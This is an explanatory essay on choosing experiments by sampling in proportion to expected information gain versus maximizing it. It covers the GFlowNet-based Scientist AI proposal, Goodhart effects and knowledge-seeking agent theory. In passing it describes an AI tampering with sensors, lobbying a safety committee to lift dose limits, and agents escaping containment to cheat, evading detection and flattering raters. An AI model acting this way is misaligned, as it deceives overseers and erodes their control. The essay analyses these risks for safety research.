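# Sampling experiments in proportion to information gain instead of maximizing it

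## What does it mean to sample experiments in proportion to information gain?

Sampling in proportion to information gain is a rule for choosing which experiment to run next. For example, a scientist might have several competing hypotheses and be able to run only one experiment. The scientist scores each candidate experiment by how much its result should, on average, reduce uncertainty over the hypotheses, then picks one at random with probability proportional to its score. An experiment with twice the score is twice as likely to be chosen, and no experiment is certain to be chosen. The usual rule in statistics is simpler and always runs the experiment with the highest score.

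*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests sampling experiments in proportion to information gain for Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. Nobody can list every possible experiment, it argues, but a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a neural network that builds candidates piece by piece, can propose informative ones without a list. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) had already given a reason closer to safety: a score only imperfectly measures what scientists care about, so a varied set of high-scoring candidates is a better choice than the single top one.

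### What an experiment is worth

The scientist starts by assigning each hypothesis a probability. After seeing a result, they update these probabilities with Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability of that result under the hypothesis, then rescaling so that they sum to one. The updated probabilities are called the *posterior*. Entropy measures how uncertain the scientist is about which hypothesis is true. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the hypotheses, in bits, where p is each hypothesis's probability. Two equally likely hypotheses have 1 bit of entropy, four have 2 bits, a 90:10 split has 0.47 bits, and certainty has none.

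The *expected information gain* of an experiment x is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | x) · H(θ | y, x)

Here θ is the unknown hypothesis, y is the result and H is entropy. The sum runs over every possible result, weighting each by how likely the scientist currently thinks it is, because the scientist has to choose an experiment before seeing the result. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, credits the criterion to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, call it the most common choice and usually the best performer.

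Suppose a microbiologist wants to know whether a new antibiotic kills bacteria by puncturing the cell membrane or by jamming the machinery that builds proteins, and thinks the two explanations are equally likely. One available test adds a dye that glows inside damaged cells. The cells glow in 90% of runs if the drug punctures membranes and in 10% if it jams protein-building, because cells sometimes break for other reasons.

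Before the test, the entropy is 1 bit. A glow moves the odds to 90:10 in favor of puncture, and no glow moves them to 90:10 against it. Either result leaves 0.47 bit of entropy, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bit.

A colleague who is already 90% sure of the puncture explanation would expect the same test to produce a glow in 82% of runs. A glow would raise the colleague's confidence to about 99% and leave 0.10 bit of entropy. In the other 18% of runs, the cells would stay dark, which would lower that confidence to 50% and raise the entropy from 0.47 bit to 1 bit. The average entropy after the test is 0.26 bit, so the expected gain is 0.21 bit. A single result can leave a scientist less sure than before, although on average a test never increases uncertainty. The score depends on the scientist's beliefs as well as the apparatus, so somebody has to recompute it after every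 result.

The formula gives the same number if the hypothesis and the result swap roles, so it also measures how much learning the true hypothesis is expected to reduce uncertainty about the result. This quantity is also called mutual information. The swapped version makes it easier to see that an experiment is good when each hypothesis predicts the result with some confidence and the predictions conflict. A measurement so noisy that no hypothesis can predict it has an expected information gain close to zero, however surprising its readings are.

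Real problems rarely allow an exact sum, so practitioners estimate it by simulation. They draw a hypothesis from current beliefs, simulate a result under it, and record the logarithm of the result's probability under that hypothesis divided by its average probability over all hypotheses. They repeat this many times and take the mean. In the microbiologist's dye test, the recorded number is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 when the result fits the drawn hypothesis and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 when it doesn't. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.53 again. With many hypotheses, the average probability must itself be estimated, and Rainforth and colleagues point out that the basic simulation method is biased at any finite sample size. More computing shrinks that error but doesn't fix the other weakness they name, which is that the score depends on how well the model matches reality. The dye test still scores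 0.53 bit even if neither explanation of the antibiotic is right.

### Taking the top score or drawing at random

Write s(x) for the score of candidate x, here its expected information gain. The *maximizer* is the rule that always runs the candidate with the largest s(x). It remains the textbook definition of the best experiment, and both *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) start from it. The *proportional sampler* instead draws candidate x with probability

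p(x) = s(x) / Σ s(x′)

where the sum runs over the whole menu of candidates. One way to carry out the draw is to lay the candidates end to end along a line, each as long as its score, and pick a random point on the line. A candidate with a score of zero takes up no length and never comes up. Only ratios between scores matter, so it makes no difference whether one measures information in bits or in some other unit. *Why Pool When You Can Flow* (2025), a workshop paper on drug discovery, describes a working sampler of this kind, a GFlowNet that generates molecules in proportion to an information score.

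Both rules belong to one family, which raises each score to a power β before sampling:

p(x) = s(x)^β / Σ s(x′)^β

Suppose each candidate is sampled with probability proportional to its score raised to the power β. At β = 0, every candidate with a positive score is equally likely, and β = 1 gives the proportional sampler. As β grows, nearly all the probability goes to the top candidate, so the rule approaches maximization. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) used this family of rules to pick batches of data points for people to label. The paper's reason for sampling was that the scores measure the value of the *next* label and change once that label arrives, so taking the top hundred from the current ranking treats the ranking as more reliable than it is.

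They also use the fact that sampling from this distribution is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of every score, then choosing the experiment with the highest result. Proportional sampling therefore maximizes a noisy version of the scores, and β sets the amount of noise.

In the Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the probability of an experiment should increase with its information gain. Any β above zero fits that description, including values so large that the sampler is effectively a maximizer. Strict proportionality is the natural reading, since a GFlowNet samples in proportion to whatever reward its designers supply, but the designers could supply information gain raised to a power.

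### A menu of 1,000 experiments

An invented list of experiments has 989 ordinary ones that give 0.1 bit of information each, 10 good ones that give 0.5 bit each, and 1 extreme one that gives 1 bit. If the question has two equally likely answers, a 0.1-bit experiment gives the right one about 68% of the time, a 0.5-bit experiment about 89% of the time, and the 1-bit experiment every time.

The maximizer picks the extreme experiment every time. The scores add up to 98.9 + 5 + 1 = 104.9, so the proportional sampler picks it with a chance of 1 in 104.9, or about 0.95%. The table gives the chance that one draw lands in each group at several values of β.

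| β | One of the 989 ordinary | One of the 10 good | The extreme one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 (proportional) | 94.3% | 4.8% | 0.95% |
| 2 | 73.9% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 36.3% | 58.0% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

The extreme experiment has only a 0.95% chance of being drawn, mainly because 989 dull candidates share most of the probability. Proportional sampling still makes it about ten times likelier than a uniform draw does. If the list had ten slightly different versions of the extreme experiment instead of one, each worth 1 bit, the chance of drawing one of them would rise to 8.8%. The same rule can therefore look mild or aggressive depending on which candidates are listed and how finely they are divided.

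### Extreme and manipulative experiments

An *extreme* experiment has a setting or side effect far outside normal practice, which the score does not penalize. Suppose a chemist wants to know which of two rate laws governs a reaction. The laws give nearly the same predictions between 20 and 80 °C, where the lab normally works, but differ above 300 °C. A run at 350 °C in a sealed glass tube then has the highest score of any candidate. The run would be informative, but the solvent vapor may burst the tube, and the score ignores that danger because its formula contains only the probabilities of hypotheses and results. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to run an experiment may also depend on risks and costs, and they suggest information gain per unit of cost as an alternative reward. That would help only with hazards that someone has included in the cost.

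A *manipulative* experiment gets its score by influencing people, the measuring process or the quantity to be learned. Suppose a biologist thinks a cell culture is equally likely to be alive or dead on Friday, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the biologist pours bleach into the dish on Thursday, the cells will be dead on Friday. Scored as entropy now minus entropy afterwards, this experiment gets the maximum of 1 bit, although the biologist has learned nothing about the cells.

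Standard theory excludes this case by assumption. Rainforth and colleagues note that the prior over the unknown quantity is usually treated as independent of the chosen design, meaning that running the experiment doesn't change the thing under study. If the scorer instead calculates the odds for Friday with the bleach already in the dish, there is no uncertainty to remove and the score drops to zero. The safeguard therefore depends on how carefully someone models the effects of the experiment, and an AI that designs its own experiments needs that model to cover effects on instruments and technicians too. Bengio and colleagues worry that their own system might tamper with its sources of information to reduce uncertainty. They propose excluding such tampering from the scope of the experiment and treating the AI's computations as outside the hypothetical world it reasons about.

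The sealed-tube experiment is dangerous and informative, while the bleach experiment is uninformative and fairly harmless, though a manipulative experiment on people might not be. A rule for choosing experiments might handle one kind well and the other badly. The 1-bit experiment on the example menu is dangerous and informative, like the sealed tube.

### Safety and cost

Whether the proportional sampler is safer than the maximizer is a separate question from how much information it gives up, since a rule could be unsafe and still give up a lot of information.

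On the example menu, replacing the maximizer with the proportional sampler cuts the chance of choosing the extreme experiment from 100% to 0.95% per draw. That may be low enough when the danger is a burst tube behind a safety screen, but it is high for an experiment that could do irreversible harm. The Scientist AI proposal relies instead on a *guardrail*, a separate check that blocks experiments too likely to cause harm, and humans run whatever passes. Any safety that comes from the randomness itself needs its own argument, perhaps like the one for quantilizers, which draw at random from the top-ranked fraction of a trusted distribution.

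The need for such an argument has grown as the design has moved toward experiments. Bengio's earlier essay *AI Scientists* described a system modeled on a theorist who never runs experiments. Proposing experiments gives a system a way to affect the world that a pure theorist lacks. The latest formal treatment, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), covers only the component that makes predictions and leaves any goal-directed behavior to separate code behind a guardrail. It doesn't settle whether a sampler built on top of that component would propose safe experiments.

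The proportional sampler spends 94 draws in 100 on experiments worth 0.1 bit, although a 1-bit experiment is available. Since the purpose is to avoid the 1-bit experiment, a better benchmark is a careful human who rules it out and runs one of the good 0.5-bit experiments. The proportional sampler picks one of those in fewer than 5 draws out of 100. Raising β to 2 increases this to about 19 in 100, but it also makes the 1-bit experiment nearly eight times as likely as it was at β = 1.

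## Why might maximizing information gain select extreme or manipulative experiments?

The example menu assumed that its most informative experiment was the dangerous one, but for many questions the most informative experiment is harmless. Still, a maximizer has some tendency to pick extreme or manipulative experiments, partly because strong interventions give clear results and a quantity is easier to predict once someone controls it. Errors in the scores add to this tendency.

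### Stronger interventions give clearer results

Suppose a pharmacologist wants to know how strongly a new drug lowers blood pressure. Write d for the dose, θ for the unknown effect per unit of dose, and y for the drop that the monitor shows:

y = θd + noise

Before the experiment, the pharmacologist's beliefs about θ follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the noise is also normal with variance 1. Dividing the reading by the dose d gives an estimate of θ whose error has variance 1/d², because a larger dose makes the noise smaller relative to the effect. Bayes' rule adds the precision (one divided by variance) of the prior, which is 1, to that of the estimate, which is d². The posterior therefore has variance 1/(1 + d²), whatever the reading is.

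The entropy of a normal distribution with variance v is ½ log₂(2πe·v). Subtracting the entropy after the experiment from the entropy before it cancels the constants and leaves

EIG(d) = ½ log₂(1 + d²)

A dose of 1 gives 0.5 bit, a dose of 10 gives 3.3 bits and a dose of 100 gives 6.6 bits. At large doses, each doubling adds about 1 bit. The curve flattens but never turns down, so the maximizer takes the largest dose on the menu, and if someone adds a larger one, it takes that instead. (A proportional sampler also favors large doses, though less strongly.)

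Even if the noise grows by a tenth of a unit for each unit of dose, the gain still rises with every increase in dose, though it levels off near 3.3 bits. Maximizing information gain also favors exposing more people, because if the drug has the same effect in everyone, 100 patients at dose 1 give as much information as one patient at dose 10.

The same pattern holds for any linear model with normal uncertainty. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) expresses the expected information gain of such models through a signal-to-noise ratio, so a higher voltage or a longer exposure raises the score in the same way. *cvxoptdes* (2026), which describes software for planning experiments, covers models with several settings. For these models, maximizing information gain gives a D-optimal design, which has the largest possible determinant of the information matrix (the many-variable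 counterpart of 1 + d²). *Optimal experimental design* adds that when the noise is the same in every experiment, maximizing information gain selects the experiment whose readings vary most. In the drug example, that is the trial whose result the pharmacologist can least predict.

Whether maximizing information gain selects an extreme setting depends on which unknowns matter as well as on the apparatus. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) works through a small linear problem with two unknowns and a setting that runs from 0 to 1. If only one of the unknowns matters, the best setting is 1, the edge of the range. If both matter, it is ½.

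The value of an extreme experiment also depends on whether the model still holds there. At a dose of 100, the patient's blood pressure may collapse whatever the value of θ, so the reading would give no information about θ, but the formula still gives 6.6 bits. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, which compares several scores of this kind, warns that all of them assume the correct explanation is among the hypotheses, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness". Maximizing information gain makes this weakness worse because it favors large doses, where scientists have usually tested the linear model least.

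### The highest estimate is usually too high

Practitioners usually have to estimate information gain, so each estimate contains some error. Suppose 1,000 experiments are each truly worth 0.1 bit, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Maximizing selects the experiment with the highest estimate. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the selected experiment's estimate averages about 0.1 + 3.24 × 0.1 = 0.42 bit, more than four times its true value.

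Searching more candidates exaggerates the winner's information gain more. The winner appears to provide about 0.25 bit with 10 candidates and about 0.59 bit with a million.

If all the available experiments are equally good and equally safe, overestimating the information gain leads only to some disappointment. The mistake matters when a lab weighs information against risk. A lab that accepts a small risk of injury for any experiment that yields more than 0.3 bit would mistakenly accept that risk here for one that yields 0.1 bit.

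Errors are also unlikely to be the same size for every experiment. An estimator, such as the neural network that Bengio and colleagues would train to predict information gain, will probably be least accurate for experiments unlike those in its training data. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 experiments are ordinary, with the same error as before, and 10 are strange, with errors four times as large. The true information gain of each is still 0.1 bit. The highest estimate among the strange experiments then averages about 0.72 bit, against 0.42 among the ordinary ones. The maximizer picks a strange experiment about nine times in ten, although they make up 1% of the options and are no more informative than the rest.

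Scoring the winning experiment again with fresh simulations would bring the estimate back to about 0.1 bit on average, but it wouldn't correct a wrong model, such as a linear one that fails at high doses.

Bengio and colleagues discuss failures like these as examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. They describe a desired objective A, which is hard to write down, and a practical approximation B. Increasing B improves A at first, but beyond some point A gets worse while B keeps rising. In one of their examples, which they call apocryphal, a nail factory met a quota for the number of nails by making tiny useless ones, then met a quota for weight by making huge useless ones.

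For a lab, B is the estimated information gain, and A is what the scientists learn minus the harm they do to learn it. Raising the dose in the drug trial from 0.1 to 1 raises both, since a dose of 0.1 is worth less than 0.01 bit. Raising it past the point where it starts to hurt patients raises only B. More computing can shrink the errors in the estimates, but it can't close this gap between A and B. Bengio and colleagues conclude that greater optimizing power makes misalignment more likely. They are writing about AI agents that maximize rewards, but the reasoning applies equally to a program that searches a list of experiments.

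### Controlling a quantity makes it predictable

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether a local referendum will pass and thinks the odds are even, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A small poll would move the odds to 80:20 one way or the other, leaving 0.72 bit. A leaflet campaign could make the referendum 95% likely to pass, leaving 0.29 bit. If the score is uncertainty now minus uncertainty afterwards, as in the example of pouring bleach on the cell culture, the poll scores 0.28 bit and the campaign scores 0.71 bit, so the maximizer chooses the campaign. Like the bleach, the campaign scores zero if the starting uncertainty is calculated with the campaign already under way.

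The problem also disappears if the political scientist asks about something already settled, such as how many residents supported the measure on May 1. A correct Bayesian's updated probabilities average out to the starting probabilities. The poll, for example, raises the probability to 80% half the time and lowers it to 20% the other half. So no experiment on a fixed fact can be expected to push the probability in a direction chosen in advance. An experiment can make the political scientist more certain on average only if its result depends on that fact.

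If a program overwrites a sensor with a number of its choice, the expected information gain is zero, because the number is the same under every hypothesis. Bribing poll respondents reduces the expected gain, because their answers then depend less on what they believe. When the target is a fixed fact and the model of the experiment is correct, interfering with a measurement can only lower its expected information gain.

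If the model is wrong, interference can raise an experiment's estimated information gain. For example, if a thermometer is stuck at 37.0 °C but the model treats it as precise, the estimate will be high even though the readings are worthless. A maximizer that compares many instruments will tend to choose the ones whose precision the model overestimates, for the same reason that it tends to choose experiments whose information gain is overestimated.

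Influence can also increase information gain indirectly, even when the fact is fixed and the model is correct. In the drug trial, raising the maximum dose from 10 to 100 adds 3.3 bits. An AI that plans several steps ahead and can choose conversations as actions would therefore gain from persuading a safety committee to raise the limit. A rule that scores one experiment at a time would assign no value to that step.

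### What theorists have proved about knowledge-seeking agents

Some theorists have studied idealized agents that plan ahead and seek only information. Orseau proposed the first of these in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) as an alternative to agents that seek rewards. Its goal is to explore its world completely. Orseau proved that, for some ways of weighting the future, its behavior eventually becomes optimal for that goal.

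These agents start with an enormous set of hypotheses, typically every environment that a computer program could simulate, and give simpler programs higher probability. They choose actions by looking ahead over all possible futures, which no real computer could do exactly. In *AIXIjs*, an online guide with demonstrations, Aslanides points out that these agents differ from a standard reward-seeking agent only in what they maximize.

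Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare two knowledge-seeking agents. The entropy-seeking agent maximizes the unpredictability of its own observations, while the information-seeking agent maximizes expected information gain about which environment it is in. A fair coin gives the entropy-seeking agent 1 bit per toss forever, even after the tosses stop teaching it anything. Leike and Hutter note that noise distracts this agent for that reason. The information-seeking agent gets nothing from a coin it already knows is fair. Both agents converge on optimal behavior in environments without randomness.

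In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed an information-seeking agent for environments with randomness. They proved that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, doesn't count noise as information, and avoids traps it could never escape.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use a *delusion box*, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. A reward-seeking agent would program the box to always show the maximum reward, and a goal-seeking agent would make it show that the goal has been reached. An agent that seeks correct predictions would use the box to feed itself a predictable sequence, and would stop looking at the world.

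Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box consistently, because it can learn little from a sequence that it wrote itself. They call their results statements and arguments rather than theorems. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the argument requires that the box can't generate truly random observations and that the agent can't already predict its environment. The first condition matters because Ring and Orseau's agent seeks entropy, so it would readily use a box full of random noise. An agent that seeks information gain would have no use for the noise.

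So the theory gives some support to information gain as a goal, because information gain is less open to tampering than reward or predictive accuracy. Bengio and colleagues give a related warning that an AI maximizing the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable.

The theory does much less to rule out extreme experiments. The agent of Orseau and colleagues avoids inescapable traps, but here a trap means a situation that ruins the agent's own prospects for learning. An experiment that poisons a river is not a trap if the agent can carry on afterward. If anything, an agent with this goal has a reason to protect itself so that it can keep learning.

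Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that certain reward-seeking agents that explore a great deal will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. The result covers agents that are guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation they are in, in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never rule out that trying some sequence of actions one more time would bring maximum reward forever, so it keeps trying everything. If one of those sequences would destroy it, the agent eventually runs that one, unless it first loses the ability to destroy itself, which the paper counts as incapacitation. The result assumes that the true environment has no course of action that yields near-maximum reward forever.

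Two of the three agents that Cohen and colleagues examine explore by maximizing expected information gain in bursts. Their theorem is about agents that explore forever, so it doesn't cover a lab with a budget for 50 experiments. The theorem is also compatible with the proof that an information-seeking agent avoids traps, presumably because an agent can avoid only the traps it has some evidence of.

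As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that uses expected information gain only to decide *when* to explore, while a human or other trusted mentor decides *what* to try. They proved that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of Mentee handing control to the mentor falls to zero. Mentee's safety depends on having a mentor who wouldn't do the things its designers worry about.

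### Putting the costs in the score

An obvious fix is to give the maximizer a better score. In the drug trial, the pharmacologist could divide the information by the dose. A dose of 1 then scores 0.5, a dose of 2 scores 0.58, a dose of 10 scores 0.33 and a dose of 100 scores 0.07. The best dose is then about 2, well inside the range. A hard limit also works, since the maximizer can only choose from the allowed doses.

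An agent that accounts for lost reward can learn to stop experimenting. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an action that always gives a reward of ½ and an untested one that might give 1 or nothing. Trying the untested action at the start has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is no longer worth the lost reward. An agent that maximizes only information gain has no such reason to stop while there is still something to learn.

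This reply is partly right, and ordinary science already works this way. Toxicologists set dose limits, and ethics committees turn down trials. But someone has to foresee each downside and describe it correctly. If the drug damages the liver at doses above 1.5, dividing information gain by the dose still leads to a harmful choice, because the price per unit doesn't measure liver damage.

Maximizing information gain also makes an incomplete list of hazards more dangerous. Suppose ten extreme experiments yield 1 bit each, more than any other experiment, and each has a different hazard. If a safety reviewer identifies nine of the hazards and excludes those experiments, the maximizer will run the tenth every time.

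Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that nobody knows how to write a function that perfectly separates acceptable from unacceptable behavior, and that a safety goal that conflicts with the main goal gives a capable system a reason to look for loopholes. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) report in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that when an agent's reward differs even rarely from what its designers want, the results can be very bad in theory and in practice. Human review helps only if the reviewer can spot the danger. Cohen and colleagues note that people may avoid some very dangerous actions simply because those actions are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognize the danger if a machine proposed them.

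Recent incidents show that AI systems exploit gaps of this kind, although not yet in choosing experiments. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Bengio attributes this to optimization, since such systems search for the actions most likely to achieve their goals, and larger models that train for longer search better. A more familiar example in the paper is flattery, which arises because people often rate pleasing answers above true ones. Flattery is close to a manipulative experiment, since the system raises its score by influencing the people who measure it. But these systems learned from rewards by trial and error, and none of them was selecting experiments by information gain, so the incidents are indirect evidence at best.

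How much oversight an information-gain maximizer needs depends largely on who defines the experiments it can choose from. If a program only picks a dose between 0 and 10, a toxicologist can anticipate most of the hazards, but an AI that invents its own experiments can propose one with a hazard that nobody has accounted for.

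## How does a GFlowNet learn to sample in proportion to a score?

Sampling in proportion to a score is easy when you can list the candidates and add up their scores, as with the example menu. It becomes impractical when candidates are combinations of many parts. An experiment with 16 settings and ten choices for each has 10¹⁶ versions, and a computer that scored a million of them per second would need more than 300 years to find the total. *Trajectory balance* (2022) includes a drug-design task of about this size, with about 10¹⁶ candidate molecules that can be assembled in at most eight steps.

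Some older methods avoid computing the total. A program can pick a candidate uniformly at random, keep it with a probability proportional to its score, and otherwise try again. This keeps about one candidate in ten on the example menu, but it rejects nearly everything if only one candidate in a billion has a non-negligible score. Markov chain Monte Carlo instead starts from some candidate, changes one part at a time, and accepts or rejects each change according to the ratio of the two scores, so the total cancels out. In the long run it visits every candidate in proportion to its score. But small changes rarely cross a wide stretch of low-scoring candidates, so a run that starts near one group of good experiments can stay there for a long time.

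A GFlowNet searches during training, then builds each sample in a single pass. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) describes this as replacing a hard sampling problem with a hard learning problem. It adds that the learning problem is equally intractable unless the high-scoring candidates share some structure that lets a network guess where to find more of them.

### Flow through a small tree

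*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets. A GFlowNet starts from an empty object and adds one piece at a time until the object is finished. The empty, half-built and finished objects are called *states*. Imagine water that enters at the empty state and runs through the half-built states to the finished ones. No water is lost on the way, and the amount that reaches each finished object equals its score. The amount passing through a state or along a step is its *flow*.

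Suppose a biologist first chooses whether to switch off gene A or gene B, and then whether to give a low or a high dose of a drug. The two experiments with gene A score 1 bit each, and the two with gene B score 2 and 4 bits. The total flow is therefore 8, with 2 going to gene A and 6 to gene B. At each choice, the sampler picks a branch with probability equal to that branch's share of the flow reaching that choice.

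| Experiment | Score | Chance of the gene | Chance of the dose, given the gene | Chance of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A, low dose | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Gene A, high dose | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Gene B, low dose | 2 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Gene B, high dose | 4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Gene B with the high dose has half of the total score and gets half of the draws, because the flow through gene B cancels in 6/8 × 4/6 = 4/8. The same cancellation happens in a structure of any size. Bengio, Jain and colleagues proved, by working outward from the starting state, that the chance of visiting any state equals its flow divided by the total flow.

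The 6 in the example is the hard number to compute. To choose gene B at the right rate, the sampler needs the summed score of every experiment that could follow from that choice. With four experiments this takes one addition, but with 10¹⁶ there are too many scores to add, so a neural network has to estimate the sum from the experiments it was trained on.

### Trajectory balance

A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of steps from the empty state to a finished object. Write Z for the total score and P for the probability that the network gives to a step. In a tree, correct step probabilities satisfy

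Z · P(step 1) · P(step 2) · … · P(step n) = s(x)

for every finished object x. In the example, 8 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 4. Whitammer and colleagues turned this *trajectory balance* condition into a training loss. The network keeps its own estimate of Z, and the loss for a trajectory is the squared logarithm of the left side divided by the right side. It is zero when the two sides agree. The training loop is short:

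1. Build one experiment by drawing each step at random from the network's current probabilities, or from a somewhat more random version of them that also explores unlikely routes.
2. Score the finished experiment.
3. Compute the loss for that trajectory.
4. Change the network's weights and its estimate of Z slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss, and start again.

Suppose the estimate of Z has reached 8, but the network still chooses each option with probability 1/2 at both forks. Each experiment then has a 1/4 chance, so the left side is always 2. If the network builds gene B with the high dose, the score is 4 and the loss is (ln ½)² = 0.48. The update raises the probability of gene B and of the high dose after it. If the network builds gene A with the low dose, the score is 1 and the loss is the same, but the update lowers the probability of gene A and of the low dose after it.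 Gene B with the low dose gives a loss of zero because its overall probability is already the correct 1/4. Both of its step probabilities are still wrong, but training on the other experiments will correct them.

The loss uses logarithms because flows near the start can be many orders of magnitude larger than flows near the end. A loss on the plain difference would therefore mostly measure errors near the start. With logarithms, a 10% error counts about the same anywhere.

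Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the trajectory balance loss is zero on every trajectory, the network samples exactly in proportion to the score. The training trajectories don't have to come from the network, as long as they can include every route. Earlier losses enforced balance at one state or one step at a time, so a high score took many updates to affect the first choices. In a test on designing antimicrobial peptides, the 100 best sequences from trajectory balance had an average score of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the older loss. They were also more varied, differing from each other by about 18 edits on average instead of 13.

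The proof requires every score to be positive, because the loss divides by the score. Designers can meet this requirement by adding a small constant, but in a large space the constants add up. If the example menu also included a million experiments that yield no information, each with a score of 0.001 bit, they would add 1,000 to the previous total of 104.9, and about 90% of the draws would go to them.

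### When several routes lead to the same experiment

In the tree, each experiment has exactly one route, but in practice there are often several. A chemist who mixes five reagents can add them in 120 different orders. A sampler that gave each *route* a probability proportional to the score would therefore make this mixture 120 times as likely as a one-reagent experiment with the same score. Bengio, Jain and colleagues showed that methods that treat construction as a tree have this bias, which can make large molecules exponentially too likely.

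*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three molecules. Two routes lead to the middle molecule and one leads to each of the others. If all three have the same score, a sampler that treats the four routes equally draws the middle molecule half the time instead of a third of the time.

The cure is a *backward policy*, which takes an object apart. For each state, it gives a probability to each step that could have come last. Multiplying these along a trajectory gives that route's share of the object's score, and the shares of all the routes to one object add up to 1. The full trajectory balance condition is

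Z · (product of the forward probabilities) = s(x) · (product of the backward probabilities)

In the example of Deleu and colleagues, a backward policy that gives both possible last steps equal probability assigns each route to the middle molecule half of that molecule's score. The two halves add up to the full score, so each molecule is drawn a third of the time. In a tree, every state has only one possible last step, so the backward probabilities are all 1 and have no effect.

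Designers can fix the backward policy, usually by making every possible last step equally likely, or train it along with the forward policy. Whitammer and colleagues found that learning was much faster on a 64 × 64 test grid when they trained both, probably because training the backward policy allows many correct forward policies instead of only one.

The correction applies only to routes that end in the same object, so each near-duplicate of an extreme experiment still gets its own share of the draws.

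### Training is an optimization

It might seem that a GFlowNet avoids optimization altogether, because it draws at random. In fact the proportional sampler is the best possible answer to a maximization problem. Let p be any distribution over the candidates, and consider

average of log s(x) under p + entropy of p

The first term favors high scores and the second favors spreading the draws out. Write p* for the proportional distribution, so that s(x) = Z · p*(x). Substituting this gives

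log Z − KL(p ‖ p*)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The maximum is therefore log Z, and only the proportional sampler reaches it.

In the four-experiment example, using base-2 logarithms, the proportional sampler has an average log score of 1.25 and an entropy of 1.75, for a total of 3, which is log₂ 8. A sampler that always chooses gene B with the high dose totals 2 + 0 = 2, and a uniform sampler totals 0.75 + 2 = 2.75.

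Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn reward. Its *entropy-regularized* form adds a bonus for randomness, like the second term above. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, proved that training a GFlowNet with a fixed backward policy is an entropy-regularized reinforcement learning problem. The reward for the last step is the logarithm of the score, the reward for every earlier step is the logarithm of its backward probability, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1. The best policy is the GFlowNet's forward policy. Researchers had believed that this equivalence held only for trees, but adding the backward probabilities to the reward extends it beyond them.

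GFlowNet training algorithms also match reinforcement learning algorithms. Tiapkin and colleagues showed that when the network trains on its own samples, trajectory balance changes the weights in the same average direction as policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method. Deleu and colleagues showed that the trajectory balance loss is equivalent to the loss used in path consistency learning, an existing reinforcement learning method. In *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026), Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues adapted proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for training language models, to GFlowNets. Their version converged faster than the standard GFlowNet losses on tasks that included generating molecules.

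A GFlowNet differs from a reward maximizer in its objective, so it is wrong to call it safe because it doesn't use reinforcement learning or doesn't optimize. More training on the four experiments moves a reward maximizer's chance of choosing gene B with the high dose toward 100%, but it moves a GFlowNet's chance toward 50%, and going past 50% makes the GFlowNet's objective worse. More optimization therefore brings the GFlowNet closer to the proportions its designers asked for. Those proportions may not be safe, though, since even a perfectly trained GFlowNet chooses the extreme experiment on the example menu 0.95% of the time.

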